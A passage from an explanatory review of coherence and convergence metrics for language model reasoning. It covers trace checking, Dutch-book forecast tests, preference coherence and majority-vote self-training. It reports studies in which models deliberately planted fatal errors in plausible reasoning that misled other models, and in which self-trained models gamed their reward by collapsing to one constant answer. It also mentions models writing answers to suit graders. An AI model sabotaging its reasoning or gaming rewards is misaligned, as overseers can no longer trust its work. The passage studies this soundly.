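- format error: the final answer isn't marked in the required way.

This definition is closer to step validity than to the two definitions above, and trace C would fail it. GPT-4o graded each response by translating it into formal logic and tagging the errors. The paper's instructions to GPT-4o include an example solution that gives the right price per acorn without showing the division. The instructions classify this step as a false rule, although it would be valid but incoherent under Lee and Hockenmaier's definitions.

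On problems the model solved both before and after training, its traces were more often coherent after training, reaching up to 96%. On problems it solved only after training, about 85% of its traces were coherent, compared with 0% before. That 0% is true by definition because the team counted a trace as coherent only if its answer was correct, which makes the first comparison fairer.

Samineni and colleagues conclude that the training improved local coherence, but that this doesn't show whole solutions are valid. Their caution is reasonable, but it rests on their definitions, since they considered formal checking impractical and didn't measure validity. The improvement is also uncertain, because GPT-4o's tags matched human labels only 57.8% of the time. Half the responses in that sample had no errors, so a judge that never found an error would have matched about 50%.

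### Flawed traces that read well

In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) had four models each rewrite their own reasoning to include one fatal error while keeping its length and tone. Two people and an AI model then judged whether 1,000 of the rewritten traces were coherent. All three agreed on 925, and they called 698 of those (75.5%) coherent.

The standard for coherence was low. A trace counted as coherent if it was a recognisable attempt at the question, and as incoherent only if it was unreadable, unrelated or gibberish. Some of the coherent traces may also have had no flaw, because one of the four models, DeepSeek-R1, often declined to insert an error and returned correct reasoning. The 75.5% figure shows that models can usually add a fatal error without making a trace look like nonsense, but it does not measure how often careful readers miss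 errors.

The sabotaged traces also misled other models. Seven models with 2 to 70 billion parameters answered the questions first without a trace and then with a sabotaged one. On average, they abandoned 28% to 49% of their correct answers, depending on the benchmark. The prompt told them to answer "using the logic provided", so some may have been following instructions rather than persuaded.

Errors also occur without sabotage, even in traces that reach the right answer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts with doctoral-level mathematical training look for the first error in solutions by open-weight models of the time. Among solutions with a correct answer, the share containing an error rose steeply with difficulty:

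| Problems | Correct answers with an invalid step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% |

Newer figures vary widely. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning counts as flawed if its quality score is below 0.8. The average on GSM8K is 55%, about sixteen times the experts' figure for the same benchmark. The models differ, but a gap this large probably comes more from the threshold than from the reasoning.

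The physics solutions reviewed by Yeadon and colleagues are better evidence about frontier models. About 16% of the correct solutions contained an error, which was nearly always harmless. In eight of the 24 solutions with errors, the model abandoned or repaired the faulty reasoning.

### Why coherence says little about faithfulness

A model that had memorised the answer to the pencil problem could still write trace A, so no score calculated from the text alone can show whether a trace is faithful. The "faithfulness" marks in Pathak and colleagues' rubric are also based on the text alone, so the near-perfect correlation between those marks and the coherence marks doesn't show that coherent traces are faithful.

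Experiments that intervene in a model's reasoning find that its written reasons can differ from the process that produced its answer. In Batra and colleagues' debates, 65% of the Qwen agents that changed their answer already gave the new one before writing any reasons, so even coherent reasons may have come after the decision.

Jiang and colleagues therefore say that their clinical rubric can't establish this kind of faithfulness, because doing so requires an experiment that alters the evidence or the reasoning. Asking the model can't replace such an experiment, and they cite research in which models often mispredicted how a change to the prompt would affect their own answers.

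Incoherence can be more revealing than coherence. If the written steps lead to 17 but the model answers 19, something other than those steps must have produced the 19.

### What a low score shows

As with witnesses' reports, a real contradiction between two steps proves that at least one is wrong, but the absence of contradictions is much weaker evidence that the steps are right. Suppose 20 of 100 traces are flawed, and apparent contradictions turn up in 30% of the flawed traces and 1% of the sound ones. Finding one raises the probability that a trace is flawed from 20% to 88%, but finding none lowers it only to 15%.

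Sound traces can contain contradictions because models try an idea, reject it and write the opposite. The eight repaired or abandoned errors in the physics solutions are examples. Software also makes mistakes, and if it reports a contradiction in 10% of sound traces instead of 1%, a reported contradiction raises the probability of a flaw to only 43%. Someone should therefore check whether the two statements conflict and whether the conclusion depends on one of them.

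A missing step is weaker evidence. It shows that the written argument is incomplete, but the step may be easy to fill in, as with the pencils. It is still a good place to look for a fault, because if a reader can't supply the step, the conclusion is unsupported. Low scores from TRACE or from similarity measures are weaker evidence still, since hedging or unusual wording can lower them when nothing is wrong.

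### Checking the steps directly

Where possible, it is better to test each step than to score how well the steps fit together. A calculator shows immediately that 12 × 8 is not 88. In a formal proof, every step is written in a language that a computer can check, so a gap or an invalid inference makes the proof fail. Different checks catch different faults:

| Check | Wrong multiplication in trace C | Missing subtraction | False premise about oxygen |
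|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for contradictions | misses it | misses it | misses it |
| Looking for unexplained inputs | misses it | catches it | misses it |
| Redoing the arithmetic | catches it | misses it | misses it |
| Formal proof | catches it | catches it, unless the software fills the gap | misses it if the premise is entered as an assumption |
| Looking up factual claims | misses it | misses it | catches it if a good source covers it |

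Most traces are in ordinary language, so a person or a model has to check them. The usual task is to find the first error. Zheng and colleagues chose this task for *ProcessBench* because it is unclear how to mark the steps after that error. In trace C, for example, "88 − 20 = 68" is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Even finding the first error was hard for their experts, who had reference solutions. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions being checked because no three of up to five experts gave the same answer.

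Some automatic step checkers don't test whether a step is valid. One in *ProcessBench* was trained on labels that recorded how often a step led to the correct final answer, so an invalid step that usually leads to the correct answer would get a high score. Giving a checker the correct answer doesn't solve the problem either because, as Yeadon and colleagues point out, when a flawed trace reaches the right answer, the answer doesn't reveal the error.

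Legal and philosophical arguments can rarely be recomputed or formally proved, but evaluators can still ask a model to identify specific errors rather than give a coherence score. One of the grading prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) requires the model to stop at the first wrong or unjustified step, quote it and explain the error, which gives an expert an objection to check.

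## Coherence among a model's answers and probabilities

Evaluators can also look for contradictions between a model's answers to separate questions. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election, and in a new conversation gives her a 60% chance of not winning. The two probabilities add up to 110%, so the evaluator can tell before the election that at least one is wrong. Evaluators can run such tests without knowing the correct answers, as long as they know how the questions are logically related.

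### Checks on related forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, took questions from prediction markets and news articles, had a language model write logically related versions, and asked each forecaster about every version separately. With F(P) for the stated probability of P, the main checks are:

| Check | Condition | Example of a failure |
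|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(¬P) = 1 | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), if P and Q mean the same | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), if P implies Q | 0.3 for winning by five points, 0.2 for winning |
| And | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P ∧ Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) | 0.4 and 0.7, but 0.5 for both |
| Or | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P ∨ Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) | 0.2 and 0.3, but 0.6 for at least one |
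| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P ∧ Q) | 0.5 and 0.4, but 0.3 for both |

Forecasts vary a little between runs, so Paleka and colleagues score violations by size. A forecaster fails a check only if the violation is at least as bad as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. By this standard, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the market questions. The score penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. Probabilities of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its negation add up to 0.9, which is as far from 1 as the total of 0.5 and 0.6, but they score more than five times worse.

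### De Finetti's theorem and the Dutch book

The score is the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. This measure of incoherence goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti. It treats each stated probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. A forecaster that gives an event a probability of 0.40 must be willing to take either side of that bet, buying or selling it for 0.40. A Dutch book is a set of such bets on which the forecaster loses whatever happens.

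De Finetti proved that stated probabilities for a finite set of events allow no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution fits them all. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if a model's answers allow no Dutch book, no further test of the same answers can therefore show them to be incoherent.

Philosophers disagree about whether exposure to a sure loss is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that a forecaster can refuse to bet, and that reversing the same bets would give it a sure gain. These objections matter little here because evaluators use the bets only to measure how badly answers conflict. A more serious objection is that 50% confidence in an unproved mathematical statement may be the most sensible response to the evidence, even though it exposes the forecaster to a sure loss because the statement is either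 necessarily true or necessarily false. Evaluators should therefore test relationships that a competent forecaster would be expected to notice.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models how likely a stock's return on the next day was to fall in various ranges, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns. One set of answers included:

- 0.4000 for a return from −1 to 0;
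- 0.3833 for a return from 0 to 1;
- 0.8167 for a return from −1 to 1.

The first two should sum to the third, but they come to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a unit of each narrow bet for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a unit of the wide bet for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one narrow bet pays a third of a unit, which is what the bettor owes on the wide bet. If it falls outside that range, none of the bets pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference of about 0.011 on a total stake of one unit.

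With many events, a computer has to search for the best combination of bets. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the stated probability of event i and b<sub>i</sub> the stake on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. Let M<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The measure of incoherence is:

$$\ell(p) = \max_{|b_1| + \dots + |b_n| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

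The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome j, and the minimum is the profit in the bettor's worst outcome. The computer finds the stakes, totalling at most one unit, that make this minimum as large as possible. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The result is 0 if the probabilities are coherent. Otherwise it is the bettor's guaranteed profit, and also the smallest margin within which the probabilities can be adjusted to become coherent. In the example, the margin is 0.0111, and raising the first two probabilities and lowering the third by that amount makes them coherent.

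Checking the probabilities of all the events together can expose conflicts that smaller checks miss. Suppose a model gives each of three election candidates a 40% chance of winning. Any two of these figures are consistent, because the third candidate could have the remaining 20%. But all three add up to 120%. A bettor who sells, at the model's odds, a bet on each candidate that pays a third of a unit collects 0.40 in total and pays out at most 0.33.

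### Coherence and accuracy across models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of stock and date, asking about 14 events for each combination, each in a separate conversation. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

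The guaranteed profit averaged 0.002 per unit staked against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

The Brier scores probably fall in a narrow range partly because daily stock returns are so hard to predict. If returns followed a normal curve, a forecaster who knew only that curve would expect a Brier score of about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. The accuracy ranking may therefore mostly reflect how far each model strayed from ordinary base rates. Erratic probabilities would hurt both accuracy and coherence, so the link between the two could be weaker on questions that require specialist knowledge. Some of the models had training data from after the test dates, which may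 have affected their accuracy.

Paleka and colleagues found that the link depends on the check. These are the correlations between forecasters' violations and their Brier scores, where a positive figure means that less coherent forecasters were also less accurate:

| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
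| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison: errors on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check may do well because it is hard to pass by hedging. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the other five checks listed here but fails this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. However, the study covered a limited set of forecasters, all built on models from 2024 or earlier, and the best of ten correlations will look high partly by luck. The combined score predicted accuracy only slightly better than a general knowledge test did.

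### How the prompt affects coherence

A coherence score also depends on how the evaluator asks the questions. When Andrews and Sarkar tested GPT-OSS-120B, adding an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, usually made its forecasts less coherent. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence, presumably because the model could make its answers fit together. Evaluators who want to find contradictions should therefore ask each question in a separate conversation.

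Repeating the questions would have revealed little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. The model gave the same conflicting probabilities each time, so this coherence test can find faults that convergence misses. It also works for events that nobody can check yet. For daily returns two, five and ten years ahead, the average guaranteed profit was 0.007 to 0.008, more than three times the average for next-day returns.

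### Why making one model more coherent may not help

Even if coherent models tend to be more accurate, adjusting a model's forecasts until they fit together may not make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program prompted the model for a forecast and for forecasts on related questions, then replaced the answers with the coherent set that would earn the most guaranteed profit against the originals. The new forecasts did better on the checks the program targeted, but they were not reliably better on other checks or more accurate.

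A small example shows why. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The nearest coherent pair is 0.45 and 0.55. Here is what the change does to the Brier score:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions, event happens | 0.3050 | 0.3025 |
| Both questions, event doesn't happen | 0.2050 | 0.2025 |
| Original question only, event happens | 0.2500 | 0.3025 |
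| Original question only, event doesn't happen | 0.2500 | 0.2025 |

The average score over both questions improves by 0.0025 whether or not the event happens. But an evaluator usually cares about the original question, and the change improves that score only if the event doesn't happen. An evaluator can tell from the contradiction that something is wrong, but not which forecast to change.

Coherence and accuracy can still be correlated across models, because models that know more and reason more carefully tend to give forecasts that are both more accurate and more coherent. Coherence therefore helps to tell strong forecasters from weak ones. But adjusting one model's probabilities to make them coherent adds nothing to what it knows about the event. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) offers some evidence that better forecasting improves coherence. It reports that training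 an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast better reduced its guaranteed-profit violations by 15% overall, although the training didn't target coherence and the model's negation errors got worse.

The newest results suggest that contradictions are useful if they prompt a second look at the evidence. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news, and compared several ways of revising its forecasts:

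| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sum rules |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to the nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking a language model to reconcile them, without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Averaging ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Training a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

The sum rules require the probabilities of an event and its negation, or of a full set of alternatives, to add up to 1. Both methods that removed every violation did less for accuracy than averaging, which left more than half of the violations in place. The trained model's accuracy improved most, but by only 2.7% when it couldn't see the reasoning behind the forecasts. Its training also rewarded accuracy directly, so coherence alone can't explain the improvement.

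Even perfect coherence does not guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. It gives probability 1 to everything that follows from this belief and 0 to everything else, so its forecasts are perfectly consistent and no Dutch book against them exists.

### Coherence of stated preferences

Researchers apply similar tests to models' stated preferences. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader could charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle indefinitely. If preferences are transitive, which rules out such cycles, and cover every pair of options, a utility function can represent them by assigning higher numbers to preferred options.

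Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Repeated choices can differ, so they gave each outcome x an average utility μ<sub>x</sub> and a variance σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup>, and fitted these numbers to the choices with:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

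Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the probability is 0.5 when the averages are equal and approaches 1 as x's average rises further above the other. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems, which become more coherent as the models get larger.

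Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that fitting a utility function to a fixed list is too easy. A model that prefers a week's holiday to a new bicycle should normally also prefer two weeks' holiday to the bicycle. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, then compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should choose a more attractive version over a given outcome at least as often as a less attractive one. Across 16 model configurations, this held at every step in only 59.5% of comparisons on average, even though the models put the versions themselves in the right order about 97% of the time.

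Their results also count against the claim that coherence grows with size. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25%, 54% and 41%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58%, 74% and 59%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 80% to 71%.

The 59.5% figure understates the models' coherence, because a single small dip in six steps counts as a failure. If dips were independent, a chance of about 8% at each step would produce that figure. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that chooses the same option in every version never shows a dip and therefore passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80%, but also the smallest share of comparisons with a clear upward trend, 58%. Some of its apparent coherence may therefore come from not responding to the changes.

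In other tests, models give amounts instead of choices. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to swap the clock for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, conclude from such tests that no single utility function faithfully summarises models' judgments about what a person would want, as distinct from the models' own preferences.

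Even a coherent set of stated preferences may not predict behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models also passed tests for cyclic preferences, but the paper reports a gap between their utilities and their behaviour. Coherence also doesn't make preferences good, since, as Andrews points out, a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

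### When "incoherent" means that errors vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" for something else, which is how much a model's errors vary when it repeats a task. They split the average error into a part that stays the same and a part that varies:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

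For numerical answers and squared error, bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their own average. Suppose the correct answer is 10:

| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Half 12, half 16 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
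| Half 9, half 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the correct answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 scores as perfectly coherent because it makes the same error every time. A model that answers 9 and 11 equally often is far more accurate, but it gets the worst possible score because all its error is variance. Averaging several answers reduces the variance without changing the bias. If a model's answers are 4 too high on average and its error-incoherence is 0.2, averaging four answers at a time would lower its error-incoherence to about 0.06, but the results would still be 4 too high on average.

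Hägele and colleagues ran models at least 30 times per question on science, general knowledge, coding and safety tasks. Error-incoherence rose as the reasoning got longer. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but about the same or higher on the hardest ones.

The researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and found more error-incoherence in the longer ones even though accuracy was similar. This rules out the explanation that models reason longer on harder questions. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can plausibly support more of the answer options than a short one. If so, the pattern might come from the questions rather than from how models reason.

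The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the definition has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "incoherent", since a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. In replies to the post, the researchers accept this consequence, and one suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They still defend the measure as a way to tell whether a model's failures are systematic or erratic.

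The measure also includes bias, which evaluators can't calculate without knowing the correct answer. For open-ended safety questions with no correct answer, Hägele and colleagues could report only how much the responses varied. An evaluator of conceptual questions can likewise measure only variation, which gives much the same information as the majority share.

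## How the scores can rise without better reasoning

A program can make a model's forecasts perfectly coherent without making them much more accurate. Agreement and convergence can also rise without any gain in reasoning when developers train a model on the score, when a model learns to write answers that suit the grader, or when evaluators adjust the test until the result looks good. Most of the evidence on training concerns convergence, because developers can train a model on a majority vote without an answer key.

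### Majority vote as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The program normally scores answers against an answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the key with the model's own majority vote. Each training step works like this:

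1. The model answers each of 16 questions 32 times.
2. For each question, a program finds the most common final answer and treats it as correct.
3. Every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. The algorithm makes answers that scored above their question's average more likely and the others less likely.
5. The next step uses new questions and the adjusted model, so the labels change as the model does.

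A question's average reward equals its majority share, so this procedure trains the model directly to converge, whether or not the most common answer is right.

### What the vote does to a single question

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time. If it answers three times, an X earns the reward when at least one of the other two answers is also X, which has a probability of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. A Y earns it with a probability of only 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Training therefore makes X more likely, which widens the gap at the next step. For three answers per question, Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives the average push towards X as:

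$$F(p) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Here p is the probability of X. The push is positive if p is above one half and negative if it is below, and it shrinks as the model becomes certain. If X is wrong, the model becomes more confident in it just as fast as if it were right.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive a similar rule for any number of possible answers. Let p be the probability of the most common answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for departing from the current model. If the algorithm fully optimised the reward in one round, the new probability would be:

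$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds on the most common answer by e<sup>1/β</sup>. If this factor is 2 and the model starts with a wrong answer at 40% and the right one at 30%, then after five rounds the wrong answer is at about 96% and the right one at about 2%. Real training steps produce only part of this increase. He and colleagues conclude that an answer's probability still approaches 100% if it keeps winning the vote and each step makes it more likely. Strictly, the steps also mustn't shrink too quickly.

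They also trained a small model on 25 maths questions, one at a time, with a related reward for confident output. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. On two of the other three, the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and on the third it switched from right to wrong.

Some models trained on their own majority votes have ended up giving single answers that are more accurate than their old majority vote. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which this training raised the accuracy of the majority answer itself from 66.4% to 85.2% on a set of competition problems. If training only made a model give its old majority answer more often, its single answers would end up about as accurate as the old vote. For accuracy to rise further, training on one question must improve the answers to others.

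### Gains followed by collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems and tested it on problems from other competitions. Peak accuracy was about twice the starting level with each set. With two of the sets, the peak roughly matched that of training with an answer key. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, the model reached 75% of the final performance that training with an answer key produced.

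After 400 to 600 steps of training on the DAPO set, accuracy began to fall while the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer, whatever the question. This maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always matches the majority vote. Longer training on one of the other sets led to a similar collapse.

Careful tuning seems to delay the decline but not prevent it. He and colleagues varied four training settings across five rewards based on a model's own output, and performance eventually fell in nearly every case. Their most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps. The number of training questions mattered more than the settings. In 600-step runs with majority vote as the reward, a small Qwen model stayed stable when trained on 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more.

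*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports training Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority vote as the reward. The model improved at first, but collapsed after about 500 steps and came to answer 0 regardless of the question. The paper prints two example responses, one about a sugar solution and one about a moment of inertia. In both, the written steps lead to the right answer (68.4 grams for the sugar solution), but the final answer is 0. Both responses earned the full reward because every other attempt at the same question also ended in 0.

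The convergence rate on such questions would be 100%. An evaluator who read a single trace would notice the problem, because the last line contradicts the steps before it. A coherence check can therefore catch a failure that raises the convergence rate, at least until someone trains the model on coherence too.

### When wrong labels cancel out

Wilson and colleagues suggest how majority votes that are often wrong can still improve a model. For the same set of answers, they calculated how the model would change if the rewards came from true labels or from majority votes. Each training step adds up the changes from all the questions in a batch. In batches of 64 or more, each question contributed less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little harm to the model's output on its own question, and the damage depends on what the wrong labels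 have in common.

This happens because changes add up faster when they share a direction. A hundred pushes of size 1 in the same direction add up to 100, but in unrelated directions they add up to only about 10, the square root of 100. The changes from true labels partly shared a direction across questions, but the errors from majority votes hardly did.

Random errors are the simplest case. Suppose each reward r, which is 0 or 1, has a probability ε of being flipped. Its expected value is then:

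$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r$$

The algorithm compares each reward with the average for its question, so the constant ε cancels. The average step is therefore the step that true labels would cause, multiplied by 1 − 2ε. If 20% of the rewards are wrong, the average step is 60% as long but in the same direction.

Wilson and colleagues compared random errors with errors that follow a shared rule. The rule took the reward away from the longest correct answers and gave it to the shortest wrong ones. In the next table, 1 means the expected change has the same direction as with true labels, 0 means the directions are unrelated, and a negative figure means training pushes the wrong way. Figures slightly above 1 are due to estimation error.

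| Wrong rewards | Errors at random | Errors by a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority votes gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of the same answers and scored 0.997. This score was 1 within the margin of error on all five models the team tested. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the team estimated that the training step would still make the right answer more likely on 82% of those questions.

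Rahman and colleagues' results partly support this. They replaced true labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer to each question. Qwen models still improved in maths and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Llama models, and Qwen on graph problems, got worse once half the labels were wrong, so tolerance of wrong labels depends on what the model already knows.

The calculations cover individual steps, and the training results come from a single model after only 20 steps. Errors from successive steps also tended slightly in the same direction, so they added up faster than unrelated errors would. Training with true labels still gave better final results.

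### Why the same reward helps and then fails

Part of the apparent conflict comes from "collapse" having two meanings in this research. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) uses it to mean that nearly all of a model's answers to one question become the same. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the model gave the same answer to different questions. The first is harmless if the answer is right, but the second ruins accuracy.

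Hwang and Hwang analyse one question at a time. They ask how strong "exploration" must be to prevent the first kind of collapse, where exploration is any part of the training that keeps answers varied. In their simplest model, answers earn a reward for matching one another, and a term of strength c pulls the model towards giving all n possible answers equally often. There are three cases:

- if c is below 1/n, the model almost always commits to whichever answer was most common at the start;
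- if c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it ends up giving every answer equally often;
- in between, the outcome depends on where the model starts.

With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and about 0.28. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration of this kind never changes the order of the answers, so it can keep a right answer that ranks second from disappearing but can't move it into first place.

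Hwang and Hwang's theory agrees with He and colleagues' account of single questions, but it can't explain why training on one question improves answers to others, or why a model starts answering 0 to everything. Hwang and Hwang acknowledge that the theory leaves out what different questions share.

Ding's model adds that missing part. Each of N questions has two possible answers, and the log-odds that the model gives the first answer to question i are:

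$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The term u<sub>i</sub> belongs to that question alone, v is a habit that affects every question, such as a preference for a particular number, and λ is the strength of the habit's influence. Each question's own term gets only 1/N of the training, while the habit receives a push from every question. If half the questions lean each way, these pushes cancel at first. But chance creates a small imbalance, and the imbalance grows while the model is still undecided, which in the three-answer case means that its probabilities lie between about 21% and 79%. With more questions, each one takes longer to settle, so the imbalance has more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of questions:

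$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\left[F^*/F(a)\right]}$$

Here δ is the size of the chance imbalance, F(a) is the initial push on each question and F* is the largest possible push. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and initial probabilities of about 62%, the critical number was 536. Doubling λ would divide that number by roughly four.

These findings are consistent if we account for the length of training and the number of questions. Early in training, wrong votes on varied questions mostly cancel out, and good reasoning is largely what the questions have in common, so the model improves. Over hundreds of steps on many questions, a shared habit can grow until it determines every answer. Wilson and colleagues' short runs would end before that point, and training on He and colleagues' small sets would settle before reaching it.

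This seems the best available explanation, but nobody has tested it fully on a language model. Ding's main test used a small network that compared sums of digits. The network never collapsed when its design removed the shared habit, and adding the habit back made it collapse. Predictions of which training runs would collapse were right 71% of the time, and the wrong ones were usually too optimistic. One network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

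### Stopping the training in time

The simplest defence is to keep some questions with true labels out of training and stop when accuracy on them starts to fall. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems. Stopping when accuracy on these problems peaked kept accuracy on the other competitions close to its best. This method still requires correct answers, but for far fewer problems.

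Training on easier questions also helped. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of DAPO questions with the highest majority shares, a selection that requires no labels, and the model continued to improve over three passes through the data. Taking all the votes from the original model before training, so that the model can't influence its own labels, prevented the collapse and worked about as well as updating the votes. However, Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model gave much less of the benefit of true labels than updated votes did, even though they were nearly as accurate.

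Checking for identical answers does not catch every failure. Ding added a reward for balancing the two answers across questions, and the network no longer gave one answer to everything. Its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task.

Hwang and Hwang tried a bonus for rare answers on 128 maths problems, chosen so that the initial majority was wrong on half of them. Without it, between 66% and 79% of the problems that started out with some variety ended up with virtually one answer. With it, at most 2% did. Here is how the model performed before and after training:

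| | Untrained | Majority vote | Majority vote plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer is right | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 answers is right | not reported | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| A separate model picks the right one of 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers available but removed most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. An evaluator with a separate model to choose between answers would have got the best results by skipping the training, at least on these unusually difficult problems.

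Outside verification addresses the cause more directly by letting a minority answer win the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each attempt into a short program and run it. If the result matches the attempt's final answer, that answer gets extra votes. This improved on ordinary majority-vote training for all five models and all three sets of maths problems, by 1.5 to 2.9 points on average. The largest gain was from 15.8% to 20.8% on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems.

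Liao and colleagues tested the models on the same problems used to train them, though the training was done without the answers, so the gains may not carry over to new problems. Philosophical arguments also can't be turned into a program that checks them. For philosophical questions, the closest equivalent is a set of expert labels kept out of training.

### Answers that suit the grader

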